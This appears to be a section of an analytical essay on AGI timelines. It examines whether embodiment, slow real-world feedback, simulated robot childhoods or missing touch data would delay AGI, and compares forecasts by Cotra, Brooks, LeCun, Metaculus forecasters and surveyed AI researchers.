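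This follows the plan that the roboticist Kyle Vedder recommends for the whole field in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. Vedder expects robot models to learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulated copies of real scenes, and thinks it is unrealistic to have people correct a robot's mistakes on every new task. But Vedder also calls getting reinforcement learning to work for robots the field's last research agenda, so as of late 2026 the plan was still largely an ambition. Robots had learned in simulation to handle gears and cables, one task at a time, but nobody had shown that simulation could teach a robot to run an unfamiliar kitchen.

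None of this affects the version of the interaction claim that accepts software as a world. A coding agent practises on the same kind of computer it will later use, so it doesn't have to transfer what it learns to a different kind of environment.

### Slow feedback

Some lessons take time to arrive, however many bodies are waiting for them. A thousand gardeners who plant in the same spring can compare a thousand results in autumn, but all of them have to wait until the next spring to use what they learned. If each round of learning has to build on the results of the round before, then:

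shortest possible time = number of successive rounds × time for each round's results to arrive

The DAgger program that learned to steer in a racing game needed 15 rounds of one lap each. If each round had depended on a company's quarterly results, 15 rounds would have taken nearly four years, no matter how many learners ran in parallel. A simulator can shorten this minimum time only if somebody already understands the outcome well enough to program it, and nobody can program how next year's customers will behave.

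This problem is central to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises. Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train *transformative* AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of the most uncertain quantities was the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. This takes almost no time if the task is predicting the next word, but might take decades if the task is planning a career.

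Cotra measured horizons in *subjective seconds*. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. The report considered three ranges and estimated the computing each would require, in individual arithmetic operations:

| Horizon | Experience needed to judge one change | Typical training computation | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
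| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² operations | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ operations | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ operations | 20% |

In Cotra's estimates, going from short to long horizons multiplies the typical computation by 100,000. More computers can finish that arithmetic sooner. But when the feedback comes from the physical world, a long horizon also takes calendar time, which more computers can't shorten.

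The report's main candidate for a long-horizon task was learning itself. To teach a model to master new skills efficiently, developers might have to let it spend hours or weeks on each of many skills. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra still saw little evidence that this could be done with few resources. But she now thought the first transformative systems might not need such training, because automating most of AI research would be enough, and much of that work gives quick feedback. This argument is weaker for AGI, since Morris and colleagues require an AGI to learn new skills, though automated researchers might find a way to teach that ability with fewer resources.

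### What happened to Cotra's forecasts

The 2020 model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. By 2022 she had moved the date to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that the model's original approach was mostly sound but that it badly underestimated how quickly algorithms would become more efficient. Cotra had expected developers' effective computing power, which counts both extra computing and better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 600-fold increase and the actual rate a 140,000-fold one. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

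The horizon estimates turned out to matter much less. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, dropping every anchor except the one with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. The essay also compares Cotra's horizons with the task lengths at which models fail half the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. These are different quantities. A model may manage a day-long task after training mostly on short ones, in which case long tasks don't require equally slow feedback.

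Cotra, who now works at METR, has since underestimated progress again. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year, the best models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reported that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though the estimate was very uncertain, and raised her forecast to over 100 hours. She also argued that few tasks are intrinsically a year long, because most big projects are collections of smaller ones that a team can divide up and check separately.

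If that is right, the minimum time set by slow feedback is shorter than it seems. A manager can learn within days whether a meeting about a merger went well, even if the merger takes years to succeed or fail. But dividing up the work doesn't make the final result arrive sooner, and some lessons, such as whether the merger was a good idea, come only from that result. Slow feedback would delay AGI by years only if an AGI had to learn many such lessons for itself, one after another, instead of reading about other people's mergers.

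### One childhood after another

More bodies do even less for a childhood. A hundred thousand robots could begin childhoods on the same day, and none would be five years old for another five years. The calculation becomes:

clock time = number of successive attempts × length of childhood ÷ speed factor

Suppose designers need four attempts, each lasting five years, and have to see how one turns out before they start the next. In physical bodies this takes 20 years. At a speed factor of 100 it takes a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks. The length of childhood makes a large difference too:

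| Childhood | Four attempts in a physical body | Four attempts at a speed factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (the age the iCub's designers aimed for) | 10 years | 5 weeks |
| 5 years | 20 years | 10 weeks |
| 18 years | 72 years | 37 weeks |
| 32 years | 128 years | 15 months |

If a company began raising its first robot at the end of 2026, the five-year version would produce an AGI in 2046, 16 years after the 2030 baseline and six years after the 2040 one. If the company started only after scaling had stalled in 2030, AGI would arrive in 2050.

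Four attempts is a guess and may be too low. OpenAI released the first GPT model in 2018 and has since reached GPT-6. If each numbered generation had needed a five-year childhood before engineers could learn from it, GPT-6 would have been ready in 2048. Automated AI researchers could reduce the number of attempts by designing better machines, but the total time would still be at least one childhood.

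The 32 years in the last row come from Cotra's *lifetime anchor*, the hypothesis that training transformative AI takes about as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and age 32. Her typical estimate was 10²⁸ operations, but she gave this anchor only 5% of the weight, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020. If effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year from there, developers passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, but by then no system had transformed the world as the Industrial Revolution did. An advocate of development could say that these systems lacked a childhood. The simpler explanation, which Cotra gave in advance, is that artificial networks learn less efficiently than brains.

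The lifetime anchor also measures growing up by the amount of computation it takes, which a larger data centre can finish sooner. The development claim delays AGI by decades only if the machine child must spend those decades in a world that cannot be sped up.

### Speeding up a childhood

A speed factor of 100 is harder to achieve for a childhood than for interaction. The high speed factors in robot simulation come largely from running thousands of worlds side by side, which adds up hours but doesn't make any one simulated robot older. Compressing a single childhood requires one simulated world to run 100 times faster than the physical one, and the learner to think 100 times faster too. Rudin's walking robots used tiny networks, but a large model is much slower. If a childhood required eight decisions a second, GPT-6 Astra, which takes 18.6 seconds for each, would go through it at about 1/150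 of normal speed.

The need for parents also limits how fast a simulated childhood can run. If the child has to grow up talking to people, the speed factor falls to 1 whenever a person is speaking. Simulated parents could talk faster, but then AI systems would be raising the child, and an advocate might reasonably ask how those systems learned to be parents.

There are several other ways to save time. The table applies each one separately to the 20-year example and lists the premise someone would have to reject to accept it.

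| Shortcut | Time to the first AGI | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the child in a simulation at 100 times normal speed | 10 weeks | The world and the parents must be physical |
| Keep the robot awake for 20 hours a day | 11 years | Calendar time matters, not just waking hours |
| Start with a pretrained model that can skip the first four years | 4 years | The learner must start immature |
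| Spot each of the three failures by age one | 8 years | Flaws show only at the end of a childhood |
| Raise many different designs at once | 5 years | Designers must see one result before choosing the next design |
| Copy the first success | 20 years, but almost nothing for later copies | Every mind needs its own history |

The second row uses LeCun's figure that a young child is awake for about 11 hours a day. Five years of childhood therefore contain about 20,000 waking hours, which a robot could get through in 2.7 years. This estimate holds only if nothing important happens during sleep.

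Raising many robots in parallel is probably the easiest shortcut, because a few dozen robots cost little. If each design has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, then raising 22 at once gives a 90% chance that at least one succeeds within five years. Trying them one at a time would take 50 years on average. But the designs might all share a mistake that nobody understands yet, in which case they would fail together and the designers would need a second generation. Two generations would take ten years, which is still half the original estimate.

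Starting from a pretrained model saves slightly more time in this example than raising many designs in parallel, and it has better evidence behind it because companies already build most of their capable robots that way. If a pretrained model could skip four of the five years, using both shortcuts would cut the wait to one year. Someone who thinks general intelligence needs a childhood, but not an immature start or attempts made one after another, should therefore expect a much shorter delay than 20 years.

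The 20-year figure depends on the first five premises in the table all being true. If each had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the combined probability would be about 3%. The premises are probably not independent, since anyone who insists on a physical world is also likely to insist on an immature start, so the combined probability should be somewhat higher. The 72-year and 128-year figures also depend on the premise that a machine must take as long to grow up as a person does, even though it doesn't have to grow a body.

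## Dates that embodiment advocates and forecasters have published

If AGI requires four five-year childhoods in physical bodies, one after another, it would arrive in 2046, or in 2050 if the first childhood began only after scaling had stalled. Rodney Brooks has published very similar dates for machines with the minds of animals and children, but he didn't reach them by counting childhoods. Yann LeCun has suggested a much earlier date for human-level AI, and other advocates of embodiment have given no dates.

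### Brooks's robot dog

On 1 January 2018 Brooks listed dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. "NET 2030" means that something will happen no earlier than 2030, and "BY 2030" means that it will happen by then. "NIML" stands for "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050, when he will have just turned 95. As each date comes up, he marks it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, shortened the list in August 2026 and graded seven more predictions ahead of time. Of the 19 still open, three are about minds:

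| Prediction | Date |
|---|---|
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 |
| A robot with a real idea of its own existence, or that understands people's existence as a six-year-old does | NIML (not before 2050) |

A NET ("no earlier than") date is a minimum rather than a best guess, so NET 2048 will count as accurate even if nobody ever builds the robot dog. Brooks gives no probabilities and proposes no test for whether a robot seems as faithful as a dog. If AGI required the last two abilities, it would arrive at least 18 to 20 years after the 2030 baseline, or 8 to 10 years after the 2040 one. No common definition of AGI requires a dog's devotion, but many desk jobs, such as managing a team, require at least a six-year-old's understanding of people.

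Brooks (2026) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his 2018 list drew on 42 years of watching how quickly research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move. He doesn't derive the dates from a requirement such as hours of experience. The mouse prediction comes closest to one of the three claims, because its idea of an ongoing existence resembles the continuity premise of the development claim. By an ongoing existence he means that no day repeats another, and he wants an agent that knows what will be the same tomorrow as it was yesterday and what has changed. But he doesn't say that the machine must start immature or learn things in a certain order, so a model that could keep learning after its training might be enough.

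### Robots in the home

Most of Brooks's other robot predictions are about products. He expected a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, to appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The last five years of that timeline concern price, not intelligence. In August 2026 he said that nobody had demonstrated such a robot and that even the product dates might be too early. He has relevant experience, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

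He also declared two predictions for 2028 correct 18 months early. One was that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before that year. The other was that no robot would routinely carry parcels from a van to inside the front door.

Several obstacles he describes would remain even if the robot's mind were finished. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking robot that loses power can fall on someone. Manufacturers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but these are too weak to support an elderly person. Robots that people can safely live with may therefore arrive years after robots that understand what to do in a house. This would delay AGI only under a definition that requires the machine to do physical work in a home.

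### The argument from touch

Brooks's most detailed argument for a delay is about hands. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, disputes the plan of companies such as Tesla and Figure, which hope that robots will learn to handle objects from enough video of people doing so. The plan borrows from three earlier successes, in which networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and produce text from huge amounts of data. Brooks argues as follows:

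1. In all three cases, engineers first put the data into a form that suited the task. They cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, arranged pixels in a grid, and broke text into tokens.
2. They could do this because people had already invented ways to record speech, images and language and reproduce them elsewhere.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
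4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. So video alone can't teach a robot to be dexterous.

For the fourth step, Brooks describes a demonstration from the laboratory of the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip.

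Brooks also thinks that companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a robot typically learns a policy, a rule that maps what its sensors detect now to what it should do now. People seem instead to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. For both reasons, he concluded in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, which puts it after 2035. Six months earlier, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he had predicted that deployed robots' dexterity would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

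This is the data claim, restricted to hands and with touch added to the necessary data. The match demonstration supports it less than it seems to, because the woman did light the match. It shows that fingertip touch is very useful but not that it is necessary, although she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so some may already work at about the speed of a person with numb fingers.

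Dyna's robots have since learned to turn a key, and Generalist's have learned to fold T-shirts, both mostly from recordings of people. These results are also evidence against the conclusion that video can't be enough. Brooks could fairly answer that each is a single task at a table, and that neither involves feeling for a coin in a pocket.

If he is right, the million-hour collections of video lack essential data, and collection has to start from almost nothing. Suppose companies had 1,000 hours of good touch recordings at the end of 2026 and needed Goldberg's 876 million, which would take 19.7 doublings. If the total doubled every six months, they would finish in late 2036, which happens to match Brooks's prediction. With yearly doubling, they would finish in 2046. Somebody would first have to build the sensors. A group at MIT has made a start with a device that fixes a robot hand alongside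 a person's own. The person's fingers control the robot's, while sensors record what the robot hand touches.

None of this concerns desk work. On that subject, Brooks concedes in his essay that language models came to use language well without any experience of the world. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need such experience, and he writes that the result astonished people, including him.

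### Brooks's record on language and on robots

Brooks says he partly foresaw LLMs. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published papers on it. He was right, since the key paper behind LLMs dates from June 2017. But he did not foresee that it would be language models, and thought it might combine neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

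He also predicted that a conversational agent that had long-term context and didn't keep falling into recognisable patterns would be in use by 2025. In January 2026 he marked this as too optimistic, because LLMs had no lasting memory beyond the text in their input. That judgment is harsh, since ChatGPT had offered a memory feature since 2024, though it fell short of the continuous learning he had in mind.

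When he has been wrong about robots, he has been too optimistic. He expected laboratory demonstrations of home delivery from 2025 and of home navigation from 2026, and by his account neither has happened. He says there has been less progress over those eight years than he expected. His record is good for someone many readers considered a pessimist in 2018, although he grades himself, and minimum dates are easier to get right than best guesses.

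His robot dates therefore deserve more weight than his dates for minds. In January 2026 he described coding assistants as real progress in a narrow field, and by the end of the year models were solving famous open problems in mathematics. The argument about touch gives a reason to expect slow progress on robot hands, but he has given no comparably detailed reason why machines should take until 2050 to understand people as a six-year-old does.

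### What LeCun has said about timing

LeCun has been less specific, and his statements have changed. In his March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he expected human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer. By October 2024 he thought it was possible in a decade or so if researchers worked on world models, according to *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024). That points to about 2034. While still at Meta, he also told a World Economic Forum panel that he expected a new kind of AI to emerge within three to five years, but he was predicting when the method would appear, not when it would match people.

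LeCun's 2026 statements mostly explain what won't work. At Davos in January he said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, and added, "We need the real world." Fortune (2026) gives no date from him, but reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected human-level AGI in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. That range includes LeCun's 2034, so the two seem to disagree more about how to reach AGI than about when it will arrive.

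Asked about the arrival of superintelligence at a summit in India in February, LeCun said "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). He apparently meant his own lifetime. This is compatible with his estimate of "a decade or so" for human-level AI, since superintelligence is a higher standard and he was 65. In July he pointed to what machines still couldn't do, such as run a household or match a house cat, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. At the end of November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported that he had repeated his comparison between what a child takes in through its eyes and the text a model is trained on, again without giving a date.

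At a press event in Seoul in October, LeCun said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports the remark as part of LeCun's case that AI is not clever enough to dominate people. The exception also affects his timetable, because his version of the data claim requires a new learning method, and developing one consists largely of mathematics and software. If eight years of research remained at the end of 2026, AI that only doubled the pace of that research would bring the date forward from the end of 2034 to the end of 2030. He could reply that the missing step is an original idea about how to represent the world, which a faster programmer won't necessarily have.

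With no such speed-up, a date of 2034 means a delay of four years against the 2030 baseline and none against the 2040 one. The delay is short for such a strongly worded view because LeCun asks for a better way of learning from existing video, rather than for a machine to spend years learning through its own body.

### Advocates who give no date

Benjamin Spiegel doesn't predict when an approach based on embodiment and interaction would produce AGI. Ken Goldberg gives no date for closing the 100,000-year data gap or for reaching AGI. IT之家 describes a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who thinks AI needs to run embodied simulations to develop physical intuition before it derives formulas or writes code, but the article gives no date for this.

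Leaving out a date is reasonable if someone thinks an essential idea is missing. But without a date, slow progress can never count against these arguments, and readers can attach almost any delay to them. For example, a reader who treats 100,000 years as a waiting time and one who assumes that data will double every six months can both cite Goldberg.

### Two questions about general AI

Forecasts that differed only in whether they required physical ability would show how much time that requirement adds. The closest match is a pair of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, each with more than 1,700 forecasters. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks about a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, none of which requires a body.

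The other question sets a higher standard. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions, and pass tests of expert knowledge and programming. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria.

| Date of forecast | Without the robot task | With the robot task | Gap |
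|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.6 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

The gap shrank by more than two years, almost entirely because forecasters moved their median date for the harder question earlier. That median had already reached September 2032 by March 2026, according to a copy on the Longterm Wiki. The median for the easier question has moved back and forth. Around June 2026 it stood at June 2028 on Metaculus, nine months later than the date forecast in October, so the size of the gap depends partly on when someone measures it.

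The gap is also larger for people who expect slow progress. The early ends of the ranges Metaculus gives around the two medians are a year and a half apart (September 2026 and March 2028), while the late ends are seven years apart (late 2029 and late 2036).

Some of the 3.2 years must come from the harder question's much stricter Turing test, so the robot task probably adds less than that. Companies train their models in ways that make the test difficult to pass. A model that politely refuses to insult the judge, or that multiplies large numbers instantly, reveals that it is a machine. But assembling a model car on a bench is a small part of physical work. A robot could do it and still be unable to bathe an elderly person, so requiring all physical work could add much more time.

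Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gives an expected date of 2036 on the same criteria. Part of the difference from Metaculus arises because Manifold's date is an average and Metaculus's is a median, and very late dates affect an average more. Even so, the gap between the two sites' dates for this question is larger than the gap between Metaculus's dates for its two questions.

### Every task and every occupation

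Surveys of AI researchers appear to show a far larger gap. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. In the previous year's survey the dates were 2060 and 2164.

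The extra 69 years can't be for physical work, because "every task" already includes plumbing and surgery. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every, or nearly every, occupation. Most likely, people imagine different things when they read the two questions. "Every occupation" may make them think of a particular nurse or judge whom they struggle to picture a machine replacing. If wording alone can move the answer by decades, it could easily explain a three-year gap on Metaculus.

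The surveys don't help much in comparing mental and physical work either. An earlier survey by Grace and colleagues, in 2016, gave median dates of 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working as a retail salesperson and 2049 for writing a bestselling book. Researchers expected some physical jobs to be automated about two decades before a writing job, the opposite of what Moravec's paradox predicts. The 2023 survey is also three years old, and forecasts have been changing quickly. Its date for occupations was 48 years earlier than the date forecast a year before.

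### Where the disagreement comes from

Leaving aside the date for occupations, the forecasts run from 2030 to 2050 or later.

| Forecast | What would arrive | Date | Claim behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 | None |
| Metaculus | Expert knowledge, a strict Turing test and a model car | 2030 | None; physical work is in the definition |
| LeCun | Human-level AI | about 2034 | Data claim, plus a new learning method |
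| Brooks | Robot hands that are no longer "pathetic" | after 2036 | Data claim, for touch |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | None |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines better at every task | 2047 | None; physical work is in the definition |
| Brooks | A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | 2050 at the earliest | Unstated; closest to the development claim |

The 20 years between Patel's date for expert-level desk work, 2030, and Brooks's last date, 2050, divide roughly into three parts. Adding a physical task to the definition moves the date to about 2033, if Metaculus forecasters are right. Replacing their view of robots with Brooks's adds at least three more years, which gives 2036 at the earliest. The remaining 14 years come from a belief about minds, because better hands wouldn't help a robot understand people.

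By this calculation, beliefs about minds account for about 70% of the spread, beliefs about robots for about 15%, and the choice of definition for about 15%. These shares are approximate because the Metaculus gap includes a harder Turing test and Brooks's dates are minimums. The two smaller shares also depend on each other, because if the definition of AGI leaves out physical work, the robots' arrival date doesn't matter and both shares fall to zero.

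Forecasts can also differ for reasons other than embodiment. Patel's and Erdil's dates are ten years apart largely because they disagree about how much AI will speed up research. Brooks's 14-year estimate is for a robot. He has published no date for a system that only does desk work, so his predictions don't show how much sooner, if at all, he would expect one.
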